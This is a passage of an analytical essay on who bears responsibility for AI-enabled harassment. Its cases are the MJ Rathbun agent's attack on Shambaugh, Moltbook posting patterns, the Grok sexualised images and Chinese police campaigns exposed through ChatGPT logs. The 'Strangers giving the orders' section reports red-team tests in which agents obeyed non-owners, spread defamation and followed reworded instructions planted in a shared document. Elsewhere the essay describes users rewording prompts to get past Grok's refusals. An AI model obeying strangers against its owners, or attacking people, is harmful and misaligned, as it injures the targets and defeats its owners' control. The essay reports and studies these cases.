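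The model companies' logs could have provided that check. Switching between companies scattered these logs, but each request includes the standing instructions and recent messages, so the company whose model wrote the attack may have held most of the relevant evidence. An investigator would have had to identify that company and contact it before it deleted the logs. An open-weight model running on the operator's own machine would have left no such logs.

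The operator released only the soul document. An innocent operator could also have published the transcripts with the private parts removed, so this counts slightly against them. But someone afraid of the "mob", as they put it, might well have worried that a full transcript would reveal their name.

### Does it matter whether the agent acted alone?

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario "doesn't matter". Either someone used an AI agent to attack him, in which case a tool for targeted harassment is available to anyone, or the software attacked him on its own when he got in its way. In both cases, he calls this kind of harassment "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". If an agent can do this by accident, he adds, someone could easily make one do it on purpose.

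The physician Adam Schiavi reaches a similar position from medical ethics. In his Undark opinion article, *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying the bot did it. Software can generate an apology, but nobody can punish it and it cannot repair the damage. Schiavi therefore wants every AI agent to have a publicly named owner who authorises what it may do, can always switch it off and remains answerable even when it exceeds its permission. Daniel Feenberg, a reader who commented on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), also doubted that software can take responsibility for anything, and pointed out that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

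The opposing view is that an agent's autonomy changes what a person can fairly be held responsible for. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular harmful statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce such statements. It argues that the second kind may fit better when nobody decided what the agent would write. It also warns that the more autonomously a system acts, the harder it is to connect its output to any one person. This "responsibility gap" may leave the target with no remedy, because the software cannot be responsible either.

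The two views conflict less than they appear to. The post did the same damage to Shambaugh's reputation, and someone needed to take it down, whether or not the agent acted alone. But most people would judge an operator who ordered the attack more harshly than one who set up a belligerent program and ignored it. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly blamed a user far more for requesting a crime than for setting a vague goal. The agent's autonomy is a reason to treat the operator as careless rather than malicious, but not much of a reason to excuse them altogether, since they chose the tools, wrote at least part of the instructions and told the agent not to ask.

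The agent's autonomy also becomes less relevant with time. It could explain why the attack appeared on the first night, but under all three explanations, the operator decided to let the agent carry on for days after learning how people had reacted.

Schiavi's scheme would deal with the anonymity that made the case hard to resolve, but only if operators registered their names or someone could trace them. HIIG's approach has the same weakness, because the person responsible for running a system has little to fear if nobody can identify them.

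### Who was posting on Moltbook

The same uncertainty arose on a much larger scale on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there. Within days, accounts appeared to be founding a religion about crustaceans, claiming consciousness and declaring hostility to humanity, and newspapers around the world covered it.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to estimate how much of this came from people, using the timing of 226,938 posts collected by 10 February. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but its posts will be less regular if a person prompts it at arbitrary times.

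Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account that waits four hours before every post has a coefficient of zero. If it instead waits one hour three times and then thirteen hours, the mean is still four hours but the coefficient is about 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

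By this measure, 54.8% of accounts were human-influenced, 15.3% were autonomous and 29.9% were in between. None of six viral phenomena, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account. The usual direction of denial may therefore have been reversed on Moltbook, with people gaining attention by letting the public think a machine had acted alone. Sceptics suspected MJ Rathbun's operator of doing the same.

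The estimate covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, which leaves out 82% of accounts. It counts accounts rather than posts, and "human-influenced" includes an AI agent that wrote every word after a person prompted it. Shambaugh cited the figure as evidence for his third explanation, a person posing as an AI, but it fits his second explanation better, and he noted that it might refer to prompting.

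Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed, so the main check on the method came from a security breach that forced Moltbook offline, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that accounts under human direction came back first. Elsewhere, however, Li attributes a high share of autonomous accounts over the first few days to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Li also describes the outage as 44 hours long, although the start and end times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

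Irregular timing can also have causes other than a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several, such as replies to other users, retries after a technical limit, and the owner shutting the laptop. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active accounts and found that 99 had irregular timing. Their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one, which no person could sustain, so an account with irregular timing can still be thoroughly automated. This does not refute Li's figure, because the analysis mostly looked at comments and posts together, whereas Li used posts alone to avoid counting quick replies.

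An account that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be carrying out a person's orders. Li acknowledges, for example, that an operator could have an agent post advertisements on schedule. The test is therefore better at detecting automation than at identifying who chose the message. It would help even less with MJ Rathbun, because the agent's attack reacted to Shambaugh's decision and so followed his timing. When Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake and commenting.

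Timing may be more useful for showing that several accounts are linked. Four Moltbook accounts produced about 32% of the comments Li collected in the initial period, nearly all of them on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could also mean several operators. In either case, the pattern doesn't identify who ran the accounts.

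Ownership was also unclear. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, with about 17,000 human accounts for the 1.5 million AI agents the site claimed, or 88 agents per owner. Most of those agents were probably idle, since Li found only 55,932 that had posted or commented, and a simple script could register new ones without limit. But an owner with dozens of active agents might not know what one of them had written. The exposed database also let people post as any agent on the site, according to a 404 Media investigation that Li cites. Until Moltbook fixed this, an owner could plausibly say that a stranger had written a post under their agent's name.

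### Strangers giving the orders

A stranger can misuse an AI agent without breaking into its account. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts, a chat server and wide powers over their own machines. They carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful, and in one case handed over records of 124 emails.

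The researchers also got agents to act against other people. In a follow-up test, one of them posed as the owner and told an agent to spread a defamatory message, which it sent to its email contacts within minutes. In another test, a researcher changed an agent's behaviour by editing a shared document where it looked up its rules. The agent refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. If someone manipulated an agent in one of these ways, its owner could truthfully say that someone else had been in control.

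These demonstrations show that such things can happen but don't estimate how often. The researchers had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Some attempts failed. When someone changed their display name to the owner's in an existing conversation, the agent detected that the user ID didn't match, and the trick worked only in a new private channel.

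The same study found that agents hardly ever used their ability to act unprompted and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to be autonomous, which is evidence against spontaneous attacks. MJ Rathbun's operator had pushed much harder for autonomy, ordering scheduled tasks for nearly everything and telling the agent not to ask. If it did act alone, that was partly because of the operator's efforts.

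MJ Rathbun's job included reading and answering GitHub comments, so text from strangers constantly went into the model. No evidence suggests that any of them steered it towards attacking Shambaugh. After the story spread, though, a commenter on The Shamblog reported many attempts to plant instructions where the agent would read them. If it had attacked someone else that week, the operator would have had a much better case for denying control.

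The transcripts could also help test such a denial, since they would contain the stranger's words and might identify the account that sent them. They could show whether the owner tried to intervene. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher spent more than an hour pressuring an agent into promising to leave its own chat server. Its owner then told it to stay, and it obeyed at once.

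## Harassment through chatbots: the Florence and Grok cases

In both of these cases, someone clearly asked for what the chatbot did, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that nobody had asked for the attack. James Florence, a computer specialist in Massachusetts, set up chatbots that impersonated a woman he was stalking, and hid his part in it. Users of X (formerly Twitter) publicly asked its chatbot Grok for sexualised pictures of real people, and Grok's own account posted the results. Both systems were simpler than MJ Rathbun, since they only answered requests one at a time.

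### Chatbots in a stalking victim's name

Between 2008 and 2024, Florence harassed more than a dozen women he knew, using over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). He altered their photographs to look pornographic, posted them with names and home addresses, and urged strangers to contact the women.

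One of the women was a university professor. The US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which Florence admitted was true, describes at least three chatbots in her name on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. Florence gave them information about her life, so a stranger who asked where "she" lived could get her real address and an invitation to come over.

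Florence chose the victim and supplied the facts, and the software generated the replies. He had to write the posts on his fake social media accounts himself, but a chatbot could pose as the professor to any number of strangers while he did something else.

Florence also relied on those strangers. The professor received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from people she did not know. Some threatened to send the altered images to her colleagues or students unless she produced sexual images of herself. Florence had encouraged such messages, but the senders chose to send them. The statement links the threats to images he had posted on a website and does not trace any threat to a chatbot, so the chatbots may have been a small part of a campaign that mostly used older methods.

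### How investigators found Florence

Florence, who had worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for ten years, tried to stay anonymous by using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's internet address, and foreign email services that do not respond to American police. He never had to deny involvement because his victims did not know whom to accuse. One victim had been friends with him for almost 20 years and considered him a close friend for much of that time.

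Florence was less careful elsewhere. FBI specialists traced some of the abusive Twitter accounts to a Google account, and AT&T's records connected its recovery phone number to him. The Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*, which drew on an FBI agent's affidavit, reports that investigators also traced internet addresses used to log in to the harassing accounts and obtained search warrants for his email. The agent examined the subscriber information for one of the chatbots and spoke to an administrator, according to the affidavit passage quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*. When agents searched his home in September 2024, they found images on his phone that the harassing accounts had used.

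The chatbots gave Florence little extra anonymity, because creating them required an account and a company kept a record of that account, as with his other accounts.

In April 2025 Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In July, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. This sentence is a poor guide to what he would have received for the chatbots alone. The possession count, which concerned files on a hard drive, carried up to 20 years, compared with five for cyberstalking, according to *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

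The statement of facts lists the chatbots among Florence's own acts, alongside the fake accounts and altered photographs. It describes what a chatbot "could" tell a stranger, but doesn't establish that any chatbot gave anyone the victim's address. Prosecutors did not need to prove that, because cyberstalking is a course of conduct, and Florence's included setting up the chatbots. He pleaded guilty, so no trial tested whether he could have blamed the software for its replies. That defence would have been weak, because he had given the chatbots her address himself.

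### Grok's images of real people

The US Department of Justice noted that a fake Twitter account in the name of another of Florence's victims was still public in February 2025, and that Twitter had refused a request to remove it. By the end of that year, Twitter was itself publishing sexualised images of people through its Grok account.

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. From December 2024, paying users could tag Grok in a post to request an image edit, and Grok would reply publicly with the result, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). A year later xAI opened image generation to everyone on X. A feature announced around 29 December 2025 let people alter photographs already posted on the site, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*, which cites a later judgment.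 Users were soon giving Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes". xAI restricted image generation again on 8 January 2026.

In a proposed class action in San José, California, several plaintiffs describe what happened to them. A woman from South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. Another plaintiff counted at least six altered images of herself in two days. A man who posted a shirtless photograph found two altered images of himself. All three reported the images to X.

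The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most widely cited estimate. It put Grok's output around the turn of the year at roughly three million sexualised pictures, of which some 23,000 seemed to show children, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The group extrapolated both figures from a sample. The figure for children is harder to estimate precisely because such images are a rare category, and it also depends on judging age from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the group's estimate of images that appeared to show children.

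AI Forensics, a research organisation, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December onwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Such posts can show what people asked for in public, but they are little help in counting images made privately in Grok's own app. Even if the true total was much lower than three million, it would still far exceed the thousands of fake images Florence posted over 16 years.

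### Users, Grok and xAI

xAI's position is that users are responsible. Musk wrote in January that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", a post that xAI later put at the start of a lawsuit, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. He also said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. This was a denial of knowledge, and a narrow one, since many of the complaints were about people shown in bikinis or other revealing clothing.

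In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, who was facing criminal charges in South Carolina. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. According to the complaint, Harwood opened accounts under false identities, and when Grok refused his requests he kept rewording them until he got sexual images of real people. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI wants him to cover its costs from lawsuits brought by his victims. Harwood had not publicly answered the allegations when The Next Web covered the suit.

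The complaint amounts to a claim that xAI lacked control because a determined criminal got around its tool's refusals. That may well be a fair description of what Harwood did, but it fits the events of early January much less well, when users made blunt requests in public and Grok complied without being tricked.

There is still a reasonable case for blaming the users, who chose the targets and requested the images. Florence used Photoshop as well as AI tools, and few people would hold Adobe responsible for his pictures. But Grok, unlike Photoshop, posted its output to a social network under its own name because xAI had built it to, so users could make a picture public just by asking for it.

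xAI also made choices that affected how often this happened. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press coverage, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Musk himself joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on an image of a man in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result. He had consented to that picture, but Techdirt argues that it advertised what Grok would do to anyone else.

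Some of the blame went to Grok itself. It produced an "apology" for the images when a user prompted it to, just as it had produced the images on request. The apology didn't commit xAI to anything, and quoting it as a response to the scandal spares the company from having to give its own. The experiments on human-like AI suggest that an apologetic chatbot may not protect xAI much.

A court can convict the person who requested an image and still find that the company was careless in supplying it. By suing Harwood, xAI implicitly accepts that it might have to pay his victims, since otherwise he would have little to reimburse.

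### What regulators and courts decided

A Dutch court acted sooner than the British and European regulators. Offlimits, an Amsterdam charity that works against online sexual abuse, applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February 2026. On 9 March, the companies stated categorically that Grok could no longer generate such content. This went further than denying responsibility, because it implied there was nothing left to stop. But the same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a single photograph of a real person. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* reports that the judge said this raised "reasonable doubt" about the companies' certainty.

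On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) banned the companies from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could use it to make such images. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. The maximum Dutch penalty is about 2% of that sum.

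Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but by mid-October it had made no findings on whether X had broken the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Reuters, as cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), reported that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

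British law also has a gap that depends on where an image appears. AI-generated content that users share on a social network counts as user-generated content, so X has the same duties over it as over any other post, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the images without deciding who created them. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. This gives it less power to help the victim of an image made in a private chat, who may be just as badly harmed.

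The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished when Vergnolle assessed it on 3 December 2026. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of the platform or a closely related system. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could avoid scrutiny by leaving their chatbots out of their risk reports.

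Newer laws ban the tools themselves. From 1 August 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people generate sexualised images without consent, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to block the law in court, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). An EU ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect in early December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Under such laws, a company gains less by blaming the user, because offering the tool is itself the violation. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law when it had not yet enforced its existing one.

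### The victims' chances of redress

Florence's victims first had to find out who he was, which required the police to use their power to demand records from Google and AT&T. The professor first noticed the harassment in late 2017, and Florence was arrested almost seven years later. The prosecution then worked about as well as a criminal case can, ending his denial and putting him in prison.

Some of the fake accounts were still online in February 2025, five months after Florence's arrest. When the judge sentenced him, many of the women were still getting threatening messages from strangers who had seen his posts. His prison sentence does not stop those strangers, and investigators would have to trace each of them separately.

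People targeted through Grok could often see the request, the image and the account that asked for it. They also knew which company had made the image, so they immediately had someone to sue. xAI tried to move the San José case to northern Texas, arguing that the plaintiffs who used X had agreed to this in its terms of service by clicking a button marked "Got it". It also challenged the plaintiffs' right to keep their names secret, but the judge let them use pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that by late September he had also refused to pause the case or send it to Texas. The plaintiffs had won each of these arguments, but they were still arguing about procedure nearly nine months after the images appeared.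 If the case reaches the question of blame, California's bar on the defence that an AI acted autonomously may help them.

Victims who sue can also be sued themselves. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over images that she said Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, saying she had breached its terms of service by bringing her case in New York. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

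A victim who accepts xAI's view that users are to blame, and goes after the user, may still need the company's help. X accounts can be pseudonymous, and many images never appear on X. One woman suing xAI says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her aged 11. According to her lawsuit, as quoted by Techdirt, xAI reported the original photograph to the American clearing house for such material, but did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address that would have helped identify him. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. Both accounts could be true, but if the woman's is, xAI withheld information that police needed to identify a user while publicly saying that users were to blame.

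Removing an image is often more urgent than establishing blame. In the United States and Britain, new rules require platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours. As Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), the EU has no fixed deadline, and its system depends on victims finding and reporting the images. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of this material is on small, often offshore sites, which the EU's strictest duties do not cover.

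The Offlimits case suggests that a charity can sometimes do more than an individual victim. Offlimits obtained an order within five weeks of applying, without identifying any users or asking any victim to appear under her own name. It also needed far less evidence than the FBI did against Florence, because anyone with a photograph and an account could test whether Grok still produced the undressed images that xAI said it could not. The order protects people in one country from future images but provides no compensation to people whose photographs Grok had already altered.

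## Chinese police harassment of dissidents: what AI use revealed

Investigators found James Florence largely through account records from Google and AT&T. In February 2026, OpenAI used its own records to expose harassment that appears to be on a far larger scale. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had been asking ChatGPT to polish reports on covert campaigns against dissidents, and those reports gave OpenAI an inside account of the campaigns.

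### The status reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) bases this account on one ChatGPT user, whom the company banned. The user mainly asked the model to edit periodic reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports were probably meant for superiors, since at least one was monthly, although Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated ChatGPT like a diary.

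According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, that had made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The reports referred to more than 100 tactics, including ordinary trolling and offline activity. For example, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if someone else had made them.

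The user's own unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe than the staff numbers because it makes the unit look bad, whereas a large headcount could be a boast or an argument for a bigger budget. The judges in the Nicaragua case likewise gave special weight to admissions because they were unfavorable to the side making them.

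### The refused plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about her;
- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents;
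- stir up anger about the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- direct anger at American tariffs;
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia and listed hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

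OpenAI searched for that phrase and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October. It appeared with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, accounts posting the same memes began using a more idiomatic version of the phrase. A YouTube channel created on 27 October used both versions, but none of its videos about Takaichi had more than four views a month later. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of it.

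The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it left OpenAI with a record of the plan from about two weeks before the posts appeared. This record is the strongest evidence in the report, because someone who had only read about the campaign could not have outlined it in advance. However, OpenAI found so few posts that one person could have made them all, so they do little to confirm that hundreds of people were involved.

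### Li Ying, Jie Lijian and Hui Bo

The user described efforts to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known on X as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. OpenAI found an X account that had posted nine replies to one of Li's tweets in January 2025, including insults against him and the group. The account then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published five tweets with the original anti-Takaichi hashtag. These public posts connect the two campaigns without relying on the user's word, but they do not show who ran the account.

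The campaign against another dissident, Jie Lijian, spread the false claim that he had died. The user said that staff had created a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posted them in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August, and OpenAI found an obituary dated 24 August 2023 from an X account calling itself the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". This match is only limited support for the user's account, because OpenAI doesn't say when the user wrote it, and anyone writing after the Voice of America report could have taken the details from it.

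The aim in Hui Bo's case was to make X's automated systems act against his account. According to the user, staff posted abusive replies to his tweets, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find those instead. By 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impersonators. But OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints, and X might have restricted the account for another reason.

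OpenAI found public evidence for some of the user's other claims but not for all of them.

| The user's claim | Public evidence that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | The website, with the name the user gave in its logo |
| Staff falsely tied Wang Dan and two other dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts on several platforms naming the same three people |
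| Staff impersonated dissidents on Bluesky before they could move there | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| More than 50 fake accounts attacked a pro-Taiwan X user, who also received terrorist images | None |
| Staff posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | None |
| Staff forged documents from a US county court to get an account removed | None |
| 300 people in one province worked on such operations | None |

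The website provides some support for the link to the police. In 2024, OpenAI connected it to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement the year before, and this ChatGPT user's reports had not yet come to light. The US Department of Justice also accused Chinese officers in 2023 of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States.

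The most frightening claims have the least support, partly because a visit from someone posing as an immigration official leaves no online evidence for investigators. According to the user, the harassment sometimes worked, and dissidents posted less or gave up altogether. Li's and Hui's accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

### AI as clerk and writer

People did most of the work the user described. The reports mention AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, but staff chose the victims and planned the attacks. ChatGPT worked as an ordinary chatbot, answering one request at a time. MJ Rathbun's operator could say that the attack on Scott Shambaugh was the software's idea, but this user had written out a six-part plan before asking ChatGPT for help, so nobody could plausibly say the same about it.

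The legal position would also be simpler than it was for the contras. Police are an organ of the state, so if the staff were police, their official acts would be China's acts, without having to prove "effective control". The difficulty is proving that they were police.

The use of AI made the operation easier to prove. Covert operations have always produced records, but outsiders have usually needed a leak, a hack or a seizure to read them. Investigators recovered Poindexter's deleted messages from back-up tapes, and much of what is known about the Social Design Agency came from hacked correspondence. In this case, the user sent the information directly to OpenAI, a foreign company that looks for misuse of its product. OpenAI's records showed what the user wanted, when the model refused, and what the user later claimed to have done. They also helped OpenAI conclude that its models had probably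 not generated the posts it found.

People involved in covert work had described it to ChatGPT before. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) mentions one operation that used OpenAI's models to write what appeared to be marketing material, offering fake social media campaigns and the recruitment of intelligence sources. Another, linked to China, wrote sales pitches for a tool that it said sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. The operators may have exaggerated to win customers, but their pitches reveal intentions that a fake account's posts would not.

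### Models that leave no record with a developer

A police unit can avoid this exposure by running open-weight models on its own computers, where the developer can't see how they are used. In one of the same status reports, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with three such models: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

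OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used these models. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the Takaichi campaign probably went ahead using locally hosted Chinese models, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* also says the group likely turned to another model. The evidence for this is thin. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, but this does not show which model made them.

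If the user had also polished the reports on a local model, OpenAI would have had nothing to publish. Researchers might still have noticed the memes about Takaichi, but they would not have had the plan or the claim that police were behind it. When a unit runs a model locally, files may remain on its own machines, but a victim could not get them from the developer and would need a hacker or a defector.

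It is unclear why someone whose colleagues had local models would send secret reports to an American company. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better, or the user thought of editing as office work that carried no risk. OpenAI's reports cannot show how common this mistake is, because the company sees only people who use its products and would miss a team that kept everything on its own machines.

### Later reports from OpenAI

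OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, again lists Li Ying among the targets. The accounts probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

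This team also asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports. One of them explained how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and avoid signs of coordination. If OpenAI is right about the company, its government clients can deny involvement more easily than a police force using its own staff, because a victim would have to prove that the clients instructed or controlled the company. The company's internal reports could help prove this, but OpenAI did not identify the company or its clients.

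The team also posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. A second group of accounts in the June report criticised American tariffs and technology policy and harassed dissidents. Its users wrote in terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. Vocabulary is weaker evidence than a status report, since a contractor or former officer might use the same words.

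These teams used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, even though OpenAI does not allow access from China and Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI remarks on the irony of Chinese operations using American AI to write about American AI, but does not claim to know why they chose ChatGPT.

In August, OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and in October it reported on Russian and Iranian campaigns. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian staff had used the chatbot to update their bosses, which revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

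The October case shows how paperwork can be evidence of control. The Social Research Center presented itself as an independent research group in Latin America, but Russian users generated its reports with ChatGPT, and those reports discussed wages and whom to hire and fire. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI concluded from this that the Russians probably ran the centre, rather than just observing it or working for it. The local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, like some of the Ghanaians who posted for the Internet Research Agency.

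OpenAI did not name a Russian agency as the sponsor. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the evidence suggested connections to Politology, which reportedly succeeded Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence business. Part of that evidence was how often the users asked ChatGPT about the organisation, which curiosity could partly explain. The evidence is therefore stronger on who controlled the centre than on who controlled the Russians.

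The Russian group was still active in May 2026, and the Iranian one was still placing articles in October. OpenAI's February report therefore did not deter every such group from using ChatGPT, even though it had shown how much internal reports could reveal.

### China's reply

On 26 February, the day after OpenAI published its findings, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about them. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was "not familiar" with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

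Mao claimed ignorance and challenged the evidence, but she did not address specific allegations, including whether the user worked for the police or whether anyone had faked Jie Lijian's death. This left China free to dispute details later without contradicting her. The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), does not include the exchange, so foreign readers who rely on it would not learn that anyone had raised the accusation.

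The reply probably persuaded few people who already suspected the Chinese police. But China lost very little by making it, and it put the burden of proof back on OpenAI, which holds the best evidence and has not released it.

### Checking a company's attribution

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's work. Anyone could search for the hashtag, look up when an account was created, or compare the website's logo with the name the user gave. This gets harder as platforms remove fake accounts and the evidence disappears with them. X could check more, including whether anyone filed thousands of complaints against Hui Bo.

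Only OpenAI can check the rest. It mostly paraphrases the status reports and names neither the user nor the province. Most importantly, it does not explain how it linked the account to law enforcement. It may have good reasons, such as protecting its methods or avoiding naming the wrong person, but readers who doubt the police connection can judge it only by the operation's resemblance to earlier cases. Governments that accuse foreign contractors often withhold their evidence too, but they can back the accusation with sanctions or charges.

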